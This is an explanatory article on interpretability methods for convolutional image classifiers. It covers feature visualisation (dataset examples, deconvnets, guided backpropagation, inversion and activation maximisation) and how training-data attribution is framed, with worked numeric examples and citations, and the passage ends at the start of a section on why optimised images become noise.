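# Feature visualisation and influential training samples as explanations of convolutional networks

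## Convolutional networks and the two questions asked of them

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "husky" or "fire engine". For most of the 2010s the best classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from labelled examples. Nobody writes down the rules such a network uses to separate huskies from wolves, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading the weights. Two families of tools try to recover part of what the network has learned. Feature visualisation uses pictures to show what a part of the network responds to. Training-data attribution estimates which training images a given prediction depends on.

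### Filters, channels and logits

A convolutional network receives a grey image as a grid of numbers and a colour image as a stack of three grids, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one stack of grids into another using filters (or kernels), which are small grids of weights, often 3×3 or 5×5. Each filter slides across the input, and at each position the layer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes this operation. The layer then usually adds a constant, called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

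Take a 3×3 filter and a 3×3 patch of a grey image in which higher numbers are brighter:

$$\text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{patch}=\begin{pmatrix}1&5&9\\2&5&8\\1&6&9\end{pmatrix}$$

The left column contributes −4, the middle column 0 and the right column 26, for a total of 22. Adding the bias of −10 gives an output of 12. A patch of even grey, with 5 in every cell, gives 0 − 10, which ReLU turns into zero. The mirror image of the first patch gives −22 − 10, which also becomes zero. This filter therefore responds to a vertical edge only when the dark side is on the left. An engineer could have designed it by hand, but a convolutional network learns its weights during training.

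The outputs of one filter at all positions in the image form a new grid, called a feature map or channel. Because the filter uses the same nine weights at every position, an edge in the top left corner produces the same response as an identical edge at the bottom right. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own feature map. The network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) had 64 filters in its first convolutional layer and 256 in each of the next four. From the second layer on, a filter also has depth, with a separate slice of weights for each incoming channel, and it sums over all the channels. A 3×3 filter applied to 64 channels therefore has 576 weights.

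The size of a feature map follows from four numbers. For an input of width $i$, a filter of width $k$, a border of $p$ zeros on each side and a step of $s$ pixels between positions (the stride), the output width is

$$o=\left\lfloor\frac{i+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1 .$$

Applying a 3×3 filter with a stride of two to a 5×5 input with a one-pixel border of zeros gives a 3×3 map. Pooling also shrinks feature maps, by replacing each small window with its maximum or average. It has no weights and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the picture.

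Each number in a first-layer map depends on a 3×3 patch of the image. If 2×2 pooling with a stride of two and a second 3×3 convolution follow, each number in the new map depends on an 8×8 patch. This patch is called the receptive field, and it grows with depth. The features that the channels respond to also change with depth. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes a progression from edges and simple textures in the first layers, through more complex textures and patterns, to parts and whole objects in the last layers.

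After the convolutions, most of the older networks have one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The last of these produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax converts the logits $S_c$ into probabilities:

$$P_c=\frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{j}\exp S_j}.$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Each probability depends on every logit, so the probability of "husky" can rise merely because the logit for "wolf" fell. Many of the tools therefore work on logits.

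### Training and the two gradients

Before training, the weights are random and the network's answers are no better than chance. Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the answer is bad. The usual choice for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example just given, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 3.17 if the third is. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write the goal of training as finding the weights with the lowest average loss over $n$ training examples:

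$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $z_i$ for one training image with its label. In practice, training does not reach this minimum exactly. It lowers the loss in small steps, each using the next small batch of images. Each step computes how the loss on the batch would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These rates of change, one per weight, form the gradient, which the backpropagation algorithm computes in a single backward pass through the network.

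Backpropagation can compute derivatives with respect to the pixels as easily as with respect to the weights, and nearly every tool in both families depends on one of these two derivatives.

The gradient with respect to the input measures how an output would change if each pixel changed while the weights stayed fixed. In the filter example, raising the top right pixel from 9 to 10 raises the output by 1, which is the weight at that position. The gradient with respect to the weights measures how the output would change if each weight changed while the data stayed fixed. Raising the top right weight from 1 to 2 raises the output by 9, which is the pixel at that position. For a single active filter, the input gradient therefore equals the weights and the weight gradient equals the patch. In a deep network, each gradient depends on both the image and the weights, but the two still have different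 shapes. For a 224×224 colour image, the input gradient has 150,528 entries and can be displayed as a picture. The weight gradient has one entry per weight, often tens of millions in total, and can't be inspected directly.

Feature visualisation uses the input gradient. In activation maximisation, a program changes an image in small steps along the gradient of a unit's activation, which increases the activation. Simonyan and colleagues point out that this is the same algorithm used in training, except that it changes the image and keeps the trained weights fixed. Many methods of training-data attribution use the weight gradient, because a training image affects the weights only through that gradient.

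### The two questions

*What makes this unit respond?* A unit is one number inside the network, or one channel summed or averaged over the image. With the weights $\theta$ fixed, its activation is a function $h(x;\theta)$ of the input image $x$, and the question is which of all possible images make $h$ large. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list the possible targets, among them a neuron at a single position, a whole channel, and a class logit. They mostly chose channels. A practical reason to do so is that there are fewer channels to inspect, though still many. A network can have millions of individual neurons, whereas *Learned Features* counts a little over 5,000 channels in nine layers of one widely studied network.

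The answer to this first question concerns a small part of the network and holds for every input. It depends only on the weights, so someone who has them can in principle work it out without the training data. If two training sets led to the same weights, the answer would be the same for both.

*Which training images does this prediction depend on?* Here the weights cannot stay fixed, since they are themselves a product of the training images. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, make this explicit by writing a prediction as a function of two things, the test image $X$ and the training set $X^{\text{tr}}$:

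$$Y=\text{Model}\big(X;\theta(X^{\text{tr}})\big).$$

The second question holds $X$ fixed and varies $X^{\text{tr}}$. Koh and Liang put it as a counterfactual: "what would happen if we did not have this training point". The change in the prediction after retraining without one image is the leave-one-out effect. "Depends on" is meant causally here, so resemblance is not enough. A training photograph may look almost identical to the test image and still make no difference, because the network learned the same thing from a hundred others. Koh and Liang note that earlier work on explanation took a finished model as given and studied how it arrives at its predictions, whereas they ask where the model came from. Answering this requires the training set and some knowledge of the training procedure, and companies often publish weights without either.

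*Learned Features* mentions a network that might mistake a husky for a wolf because the background is snowy. To answer the first question, an investigator would pick a channel in a late layer and might find that it responds to snow in any picture. To answer the second, the investigator would start from the misclassified husky and might find a set of training photographs of wolves in snow without which the network would have labelled it correctly. Either finding could be true without the other. A snow channel may exist but have little effect on the "wolf" logit, and the wolf photographs may matter because of the animals in them rather than the snow.

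### Heat maps answer something else

The most familiar explanations of image classifiers are heat maps, or saliency maps, which mark the pixels of one picture that matter most to its label. Simonyan and colleagues computed theirs from the input gradient of a class logit, evaluated once at the photograph in question. The brightness of the map at a pixel is the largest absolute value of the gradient across the three colours:

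$$M_{ij}=\max_{c\,\in\,\{\text{R,G,B}\}}\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ijc}}\right| .$$

Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate the derivative with one pixel. When its red value rises from 232 to 233 and nothing else changes, the cat score drops from 96.5% to 96.4%. A saliency map collects these derivatives for every pixel. It describes the effect of tiny changes to one image, and it tends to be noisy and hard to read beyond a rough region of interest.

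The same 2013 paper also used this gradient to synthesise images representing whole classes. For a heat map, the program computes the gradient once and displays it. For a class image, it starts with a blank image and repeatedly computes the gradient and adjusts the image, so the result represents the class rather than a particular photograph. In the husky example, a heat map might highlight the snow. This would show where the evidence is in that picture, but not whether the network responds to whiteness, texture or the animal's outline against a pale background, or which training images are responsible.

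The terms for these overlap. Olah and colleagues use "attribution" for heat maps and note that some papers had also called those "feature visualization". Mucsányi and colleagues use attribution for both, with attribution to test features meaning heat maps and attribution to training samples referring to the second question.

### The networks and datasets that recur

Most of the experiments use a handful of networks and three datasets.

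| Name | Description |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | Five convolutional and three fully connected layers; winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest and the start of the deep learning boom |
| VGG | Oxford design of 2014 with 16 or 19 layers of weights and 3×3 filters throughout |
| GoogLeNet, later renamed InceptionV1 | Google design of 2014 with 22 layers, whose modules run filters of several sizes side by side |
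| ResNet | Microsoft design of 2015 with "skip connections" that add a block's input to its output, so that very deep networks remain trainable |
| MNIST | 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, in the version that most papers use |

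The name ImageNet also refers to a much larger collection, which Mucsányi and colleagues report as having 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Dataset size matters more for the second question than for the first. Measuring every leave-one-out effect directly would require training 50,000 networks for CIFAR-10 and well over a million for ImageNet. Tests of training-data attribution therefore mostly use the small datasets, while the best-known feature visualisations come from ImageNet networks, especially GoogLeNet.

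### Convolutional networks in 2026

Convolutional networks are no longer the default for large models. Since the end of 2020, much of the field has moved to the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and, through an operation called attention, lets each patch take in information from every other patch within a single layer. Large models that handle both images and text commonly use a vision transformer to process the images. The two designs have similar accuracy on ImageNet. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *ViT-5* that their new transformer reaches 84.2%, while ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network of about the same size, reaches 83.8%.

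Convolutional networks are still used where computing power or labelled data is limited. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a family of general-purpose vision models that includes ConvNeXt networks for devices with limited resources, trained to imitate a much larger transformer with 6.7 billion weights. The largest ConvNeXt needs 38 billion operations for a 256×256 image, while the family's transformer closest to it in size needs 163 billion. *MedNeXt-v2* (Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2025) tests networks on outlining organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans, a task for which expert labels are expensive. When trained from scratch on four datasets, its convolutional network reached a mean overlap with the experts' outlines of 88.0 out of 100, compared with 81.3 for a network built on a vision transformer. Schroeder (2026), in *Where Global Context and Weight Sharing Work in Compact Vision Backbones*,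 built a hybrid by adding attention to a small convolutional network and gained about one percentage point on ImageNet, though from a single pair of training runs.

The second question applies unchanged to transformers, since answering it requires only a training set, a loss and weights. The first applies less directly, because although a program can still follow the input gradients of a transformer's units, attention can give a unit the whole image as its receptive field from the first layer on. In that case, a researcher cannot crop a photograph to the small patch that excited an early unit, the way they can with a convolutional network.

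## Reading hidden activations with real images

### Feature maps and dataset examples

The simplest way to look inside a convolutional network is to run a photograph through it and draw each feature map as a small grey picture, bright where the activation is high. AlexNet's last convolutional layer gives 256 such pictures of 13×13 cells. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) presented a tool that draws them for every layer while the network processes a photograph or live video, so a user can move an object in front of a camera and see which channels' activations move with it. A feature map shows where in one image a channel is active, but it gives little idea of what the channel responds to there, because a channel that is active on a face may also be active on many things not in the image.

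The usual next step is to hold the channel fixed and vary the photograph:

1. Choose a channel and a large set of photographs.
2. Run every photograph through the network, and record the channel's highest activation and its position in the feature map.
3. Sort the photographs by this number and keep the top *k*, often nine.
4. Trace each recorded position back to its receptive field and crop the photograph to that area.
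5. Put the crops side by side and look for what they have in common.

These crops are the channel's dataset examples. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) applies a version of this procedure to a network much like AlexNet. It ranks about 10 million regions of photographs by a unit's activation, drops regions that overlap a higher-ranked one, and displays the top 16. In the last pooling layer, one unit responded to human faces, another to text, another to red blobs, and a fourth to both dog faces and arrays of dots.

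Step 4 is less exact than it looks because a unit in that layer has a receptive field of 195×195 pixels in a 227×227 image, so the "crop" can be most of the photograph. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured how much of this area matters. They took a unit's top images, covered a different 11×11 patch in each of about 5,000 copies of every image, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last pooling layer of an ImageNet network, the region that affected the activation averaged about 70 pixels wide, roughly an eighth of the theoretical area. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence within a receptive field is roughly Gaussian, so pixels near the edge have little effect, which explains part of the gap.

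Zhou's team then showed paid workers the 60 images that activated each unit most, cropped to the region that activated it. The workers named a common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. A unit's precision is the share of its images that fit the theme, and about 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. Objects made up a larger share of the themes in a network trained only to name scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, than in the network trained on ImageNet's object labels.

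### The deconvolutional network

Even a tight crop contains more than the unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tried to show which structure inside the crop had produced the activation. Their deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, is the trained network run in reverse, from one activation back to pixels:

1. Run a photograph forward. In every max-pooling window, record the position of the maximum, which they call a switch.
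2. In the layer of interest, set all activations except one to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero, since the forward feature maps have no negative values either.
5. Filter: apply the layer's filters in transposed form, which in practice means flipped vertically and horizontally.
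6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, until the result is an image.

Suppose a 2×2 window held 1 and 7 in its top row and 3 and 2 in its bottom row. Pooling passed on the 7, and the switch recorded "top right". If a value of 4 returns to this window, it goes in the top right cell and the other three cells get zero. Transposed filtering then spreads each value over the patch beneath it in proportion to the filter's weights. The vertical-edge filter in the previous section had an output of 12, so this step gives −12 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 12 on the right. This pattern is an edge with its dark side on the left.

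Zeiler and Fergus displayed these projections for each channel's nine strongest activations, next to the corresponding image patches. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections all showed grass in the background. To check the projections, they slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded a channel's total activity. Activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. The same experiment showed that a strongly active channel does not necessarily determine the label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to the lettering, while the probability of the correct class depended most on a wheel.

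Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve AlexNet. Its first-layer filters act directly on pixels, so they can be viewed without a deconvnet. They were a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. Projections from the second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a grid samples an image too coarsely, which Zeiler and Fergus traced to the first layer's stride of four pixels. They reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and the stride from four to two. On ImageNet's validation images, the top-5 error (the share of images whose correct class is not among the five highest-scoring) fell from 18.1% in their replication of AlexNet to 16.5%, and the top-1 error fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

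AlexNet had been split across two processors, which left out many connections in its third, fourth and fifth layers. The new network restored them, so the smaller filters and stride may not account for all of the 1.6 points. Still, the pictures suggested a specific fault and a way to fix it, and the network with that fix performed better.

### Does the picture come from the unit or from the photograph?

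The switches are recorded from one photograph, so the projection is specific to that photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) makes this point and tests the deconvnet on a network without max-pooling, which has no switches to record. The deconvnet gave clear patterns for the lowest layers but no recognisable structure for higher ones. The paper proposes guided backpropagation as an alternative that works without switches.

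Guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and the ordinary gradient behind saliency maps differ mainly in how they pass back through a ReLU. Let $y$ be the number that entered the ReLU on the way up and $R$ the number that arrives from above on the way down. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write the number $T$ that continues downward as

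$$T=\begin{cases}\mathbb{1}[y>0]\,R & \text{gradient}\\ \max(R,0) & \text{deconvnet}\\ \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,\max(R,0) & \text{guided backpropagation,}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y>0]$ is 1 if $y$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Four cells with different signs show the effect:

| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Cell D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$, on the way up | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 |
| $R$, on the way down | 5 | 6 | −2 | −7 |
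| Gradient | 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces much crisper pictures than the gradient. Nie and his co-authors argue that the crispness comes largely from the input image. They proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns that image even in an untrained three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters.

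At each patch, the forward ReLU keeps only the filters whose product with the patch is positive, so these random filters resemble the patch slightly more than expected by chance. The backward ReLU removes every negative contribution, so the remaining filters all add up with the same sign. Their random differences average out, leaving their shared likeness to the patch. Repeated over all patches, this redraws the photograph. With the true gradient, about half of the filters enter with a minus sign, so the likeness cancels and only noise is left. The deconvnet ignores the forward ReLU and also gives noise in this small network. Adding max-pooling changes this, because the switches mostly select positive cells, much as the forward ReLU would.

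The experiments agreed with the theory. In a VGG-16 network with random weights, both methods reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat in fine detail. In the trained network they recovered only part of it, since the trained filters block patches that lack edges or other learned patterns. The choice of class logit for the backward pass hardly mattered. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the pictures for two randomly chosen logits differed far less than the corresponding saliency maps. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The saliency map changed markedly, but the pictures from the other two methods stayed almost the same.

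These tests start from class logits, which mix signals from thousands of fully connected units. Zeiler and Fergus started from single activations in convolutional layers, a case the tests cover less directly. But the same two ReLU rules apply there, so a crisp dog's face in a projection is weak evidence that the unit responds to dogs' faces. The grey-square test is better evidence because it doesn't involve a backward pass. A later survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), still counts high resolution as the main strength of both methods. It adds that neither satisfies the sensitivity axiom, which requires a method to give some credit to any input feature if changing only that feature changes the output.

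### Inverting a layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, kept no switches. They threw away everything except the activations of one layer and tried to rebuild the photograph from those. If $\Phi(x)$ stands for the layer's activations on an image $x$, and $\Phi_0$ for its activations on the original photograph, the reconstruction is (leaving out a constant that rescales the image)

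$$x^*=\arg\min_x\ \frac{\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert^2}{\lVert\Phi_0\rVert^2}+\lambda_\alpha\sum_{i,j}|x_{ij}|^{\alpha}+\lambda_V\sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{ij})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{ij})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}.$$

The first term is small when the new image produces nearly the same activations as the old one. The other two are image priors, which keep the result close to what natural images look like. The second term, with $\alpha=6$, penalises extreme pixel values. The third, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Setting $\beta=1$ left isolated bright spikes in the reconstructions, and $\beta=2$ removed them but added some blur. The program starts from random noise and runs gradient descent on the image for several hundred steps.

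Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of a close copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs. Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost exact, and those from the later convolutional layers were still recognisable but increasingly blurred. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers were arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. From the last layers, a photograph of a flamingo came back as several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. By this depth the network keeps a rough record of what is in the photograph but has lost much of the information about its position and size.

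They could also invert a subset of channels. AlexNet's early layers have two separate groups of channels. Inverting one group recovered mainly coarse colour, and inverting the other recovered fine differences in brightness, although the network's design did not assign them these roles.

The measured errors compare activations, not pixels. At the logits, the average error was 8.5% of the typical distance between the activations of two different photographs, so the collage of flamingos produces nearly the same logits as the original. When total variation had a hundredth of the weight, the error fell to 5.3%, but Mahendran and Vedaldi report that images made with a much weaker prior barely resemble natural ones. A great many images, most of them unnatural, are compatible with the activations, and the prior selects one that a person can interpret. Differences between several reconstructions of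 one photograph are good evidence of what a layer discards, but a detail that appears in a reconstruction is weaker evidence that the layer kept it.

The same caution applies to *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015), which trained a second network to reconstruct images from the first network's activations. The second network recovered colours and rough contours from high layers, and even from the predicted class probabilities. Those probabilities must contain more information than the name of the most likely class, although the second network may also have learned the usual colours of things such as flamingos.

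### Dogs or fur

Inversion describes a whole layer. For a single unit, dataset examples are still the standard evidence from real images, but they have a weakness that more data of the same kind will not fix.

A unit whose nine top crops all show dogs may not be a dog detector. Photographs of dogs also tend to contain fur, dark eyes, wet noses and lawns, and a unit that responded to just one of these could have the same nine crops. *Feature Visualization* describes such a case in a middle layer of GoogLeNet. An image synthesised to excite one channel looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. In a set of images synthesised to excite the same channel but differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had edges curving the other way, which suggested that the channel responds mostly to the texture of fur. The real photographs that activated it included one of a spoon with a colour and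 texture close to dog fur.

The spoon is more informative than another hundred dogs would be, because it has the texture but none of the dogs' other features. Finding it was luck, since a dataset separates two properties only if it happens to include images with one and not the other, and for many pairs it won't. Covering part of an image is of limited help, because a grey square over a dog's forehead hides the fur, the markings and the outline of the head together. To find out which property causes an activation, an experimenter has to change one property and keep the others the same. Synthesis offers more freedom to do this, though synthetic images have not always done better than real ones in experiments with human viewers.

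The unit that responded to both dog faces and dot arrays may be a similar case. Two eyes and a nose are three dark dots on a lighter background, so the unit could be responding to dots in both. Or it may be polysemantic, responding to things that have nothing in common. Sixteen crops don't show which explanation is right, and they may not even show that the unit responds to more than one kind of thing. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out that the top nine images may reflect only one of several kinds of feature that activate a unit.

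### Below the top images

The top nine or sixty images are also a tiny and unusual sample of what a unit responds to. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded the activations of thousands of AlexNet units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit in the first fully connected layer looked like a monarch butterfly detector because 59 of its top 60 images showed monarchs. But the set contained 1,241 monarchs, and the other 1,182 were spread over the whole range of activations below the top 60, including 72 that did not activate the unit at all.

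A lower threshold catches more monarchs but also more images of other things. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from the rest, over 99% of the images above it showed something else. This is partly because monarchs make up fewer than one in 500 of the photographs, so even if only a tenth of the other images exceeded the threshold, there would be some 72,000 false positives. The unit does carry a good deal of information about monarchs, but Gale and colleagues conclude that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarch photographs than elsewhere. This is the same problem as in the fur example, but here it has been measured.

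Other networks show a similar drift. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which automatically describes units in words, finds that its descriptions fit the top 0.1% of a unit's images well, but that the top 1% and 5% often show different things. Descriptions of colours continued to fit better than descriptions of objects. As the paper acknowledges, scarcity explains some of this too, because once the few images of a rare object are used up, the next in rank must show something else. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) varied the cut-off for 100 random units of a ResNet, and wider cut-offs likewise gave more colour labels and fewer scene labels.

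Photographs that activate a unit moderately can also be informative. For units in the output layer, *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) suggests that these may include many mislabelled photographs and many that lack a misleading cue the network relies on, such as a typical background. Someone who looks only at the photographs with the highest activations would see the cue in every one and have none without it for comparison.

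A simple remedy is to divide the range from zero to the maximum activation into intervals and draw images at random from each, instead of taking only the highest activations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) does this with ten intervals. Sometimes the weaker activations still fit the simple reading of a unit. *Curve Detectors* examined images at different activation levels for a family of GoogLeNet units that respond to curved lines. The weak activations came from straight edges and angles, which are similar to curves, and any unrelated second function would have to be rare.

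## Synthesising an image that excites a unit

Activation maximisation searches over all possible pixel values, so it does not depend on a collection of photographs. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the idea for small networks without convolutions, trained on handwritten digits and on 12×12 patches of natural scenes. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to convolutional ImageNet classifiers in 2013.

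### The algorithm

Erhan's team look for the image of a fixed length $\rho$ that gives the highest activation:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho}h(x;\theta).$$

The length $\lVert x\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. It has to be limited somehow, because otherwise a program could often raise the activation without end just by increasing the contrast. The search goes as follows:

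1. Choose a starting image $x_0$. Erhan and colleagues gave each pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image forward to get the activation, then backward to get its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel a little along the gradient: $x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\partial h/\partial x_t$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. Rescale the image to length $\rho$, here the average length of the images in the dataset.
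5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation stops rising noticeably, or for a fixed number of steps.

Simonyan and colleagues replaced the fixed length with a penalty and maximised $S_c(x)-\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$, where $S_c$ is the logit for class $c$. They started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training image because their network had been trained on images with that average subtracted. They added the average back before displaying the result.

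Researchers choose the step size by trial and error, though Erhan's team found that one value suited all the units in a layer. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) always take 1,000 steps in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, and most of the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560. The "maximum" in these papers is usually the image at which the program stopped, and the search may not have finished by then, since Olah and his co-authors saw continued improvement as they increased the number of steps exponentially.

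A linear unit with three inputs shows the algorithm at work. Let its weights be $w=(3,4,0)$ and let the input have length 1. The activation is

$$w\cdot x=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\phi=5\cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the input and the weights. It is highest when the two point the same way, so the best input is $w/5=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and the activation is $3\times0.6+4\times0.8=5$. Putting everything into the input with the largest weight, $(0,1,0)$, gives only 4.

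Gradient ascent reaches the same answer. The gradient of a linear unit is $w$ everywhere. From the worst reasonable start, $(0,0,1)$, where the activation is zero, a step of 0.1 gives $(0.3,\,0.4,\,1)$. Rescaling to unit length gives about $(0.27,\,0.36,\,0.89)$ and an activation of 2.24. The next two steps give activations of 3.64 and 4.36, and after ten steps the activation is 4.998. With Simonyan's penalty, the best input is $w/(2\lambda)$, which is again $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ if $\lambda=2.5$. A weaker penalty gives the same pattern with more contrast.

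For a linear unit, the synthesised image is a copy of the weights, so no search is needed. The same is true of a single filter in the first convolutional layer. For example, the best patch for the vertical-edge filter has a dark left column and a bright right column.

### Behind many layers

Deeper units have no such stored picture. Their gradient changes with the image, because each step can switch ReLUs on or off.

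Suppose that a second-layer unit adds the output of the vertical-edge filter, with its bias of −10, to the output of its mirror image. This unit responds to an edge with the dark side on either the left or the right. It has two best images, and gradient ascent climbs towards whichever is nearer to the start. Their average is an even grey, which doesn't excite the unit. If the search starts there, both filters are below zero, so their ReLUs pass back a gradient of zero and the image never changes. A large network usually has some active path to the target, so searches seldom get stuck this completely. But the result can depend on the start, and it may not be the best image overall.

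Erhan and colleagues expected this to cause trouble, so they ran the search from nine random images for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation. To their surprise, most of the nine runs for a third-layer unit produced roughly the same pattern and similar activations. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units, and it mostly excited the unit they had made it for. The networks had three layers and took grey images of at most 28×28 pixels, so the finding may not carry over to ImageNet classifiers. However, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* reports that different random starts often lead to similar images in later networks too. Even when the runs agree, the unit may also respond strongly to another kind of input that all of them missed.

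### Choosing what to maximise

The target can be any number the network computes from the image. In the table, $h_{ijk}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ of its feature map.

| Target | Quantity to maximise | What the image tends to contain |
|---|---|---|
| One position | $h_{ijk}$ | One pattern, inside that position's receptive field |
| Channel | $\sum_{i,j}h_{ijk}$ | The channel's pattern, often repeated across the image |
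| Layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{i,j,k}h_{ijk}^2$ | More of whatever the starting image already excited |
| Class logit | $S_c$ | Anything that raises the score of class $c$ |
| Class probability | $P_c$ | Anything that raises the score of class $c$ or lowers the others |

The target can also be a weighted combination of units. *Probing the Probes* (2025) synthesises images whose activations in a layer align as closely as possible with a chosen direction, such as one meant to represent "boat". *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) maximises features that a small second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a convolutional network's activations.

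DeepDream became the best known of these methods, largely for its strange pictures. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) started from a photograph instead of noise and amplified everything that one layer detected in it. The objective squares each activation $h$, which creates a feedback loop. The derivative of $h^2$ is $2h$ times the derivative of $h$, so an activation of 10 counts ten times as much in the update as an activation of 1. If part of a cloud weakly excites units that respond to birds, the first steps make it slightly more like a bird, those units become more active, and the next steps give them more weight. Low layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while high layers produced whole animals, since the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals. Google Research's *DeepDream* made the code public and let users pick the layer.

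A DeepDream picture is hard to use as an explanation because it mixes hundreds of channels, and which of them dominate depends on the photograph. For example, horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. The picture shows roughly how complex a layer's features are, but little about any one of them.

Class images are easier to check against expectations. For "dumbbell", Mordvintsev and colleagues got dumbbells with muscular arms attached, and suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The image includes the arm because the arm raises the logit, whether or not it is part of the object. Adding more copies of the object can also keep raising the logit, which may be why Zhu and Cangelosi's images for MobileNet, a small convolutional network, contain several ladybirds or butterflies.

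Most researchers who want a class image maximise the logit instead of the probability. Simonyan and colleagues tried both, and the probability gave poor pictures. Their explanation is that the probability also rises when the other logits fall. If a change to the image moves the logits from 4, 2 and 1 (the example in the first section) to 3, −2 and −3, the probability of the first class rises from 84% to 99%, although its logit falls. A program that maximises the probability may use its steps to remove signs of the other 999 classes.

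*Feature Visualization* offers an alternative explanation, that softmax makes the optimisation harder. The derivative of $P_c$ with respect to $S_c$ is $P_c(1-P_c)$, which is close to zero when the probability is near 0 or 1. An image of noise may give one class among a thousand a probability of 0.001, so the gradient is very small in the first steps. A mathematically equivalent objective is easier to optimise, but in the authors' experience it gave no better images, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

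*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* notes that an image made for the "hartebeest" logit is likely to excite "impala" as well, possibly more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. Finding out what separates hartebeests from impalas needs a target that penalises the impala logit, such as the hartebeest probability.

### Why the result is noise

When the only constraint is a limit on the image's norm, activation maximisation on an ImageNet classifier usually fails to produce a recognisable picture. The activation rises as intended, but the image fills with high-frequency patterns. This seems to happen because trained networks respond strongly to patterns that no photograph contains, and because the gradient leads the search towards them.

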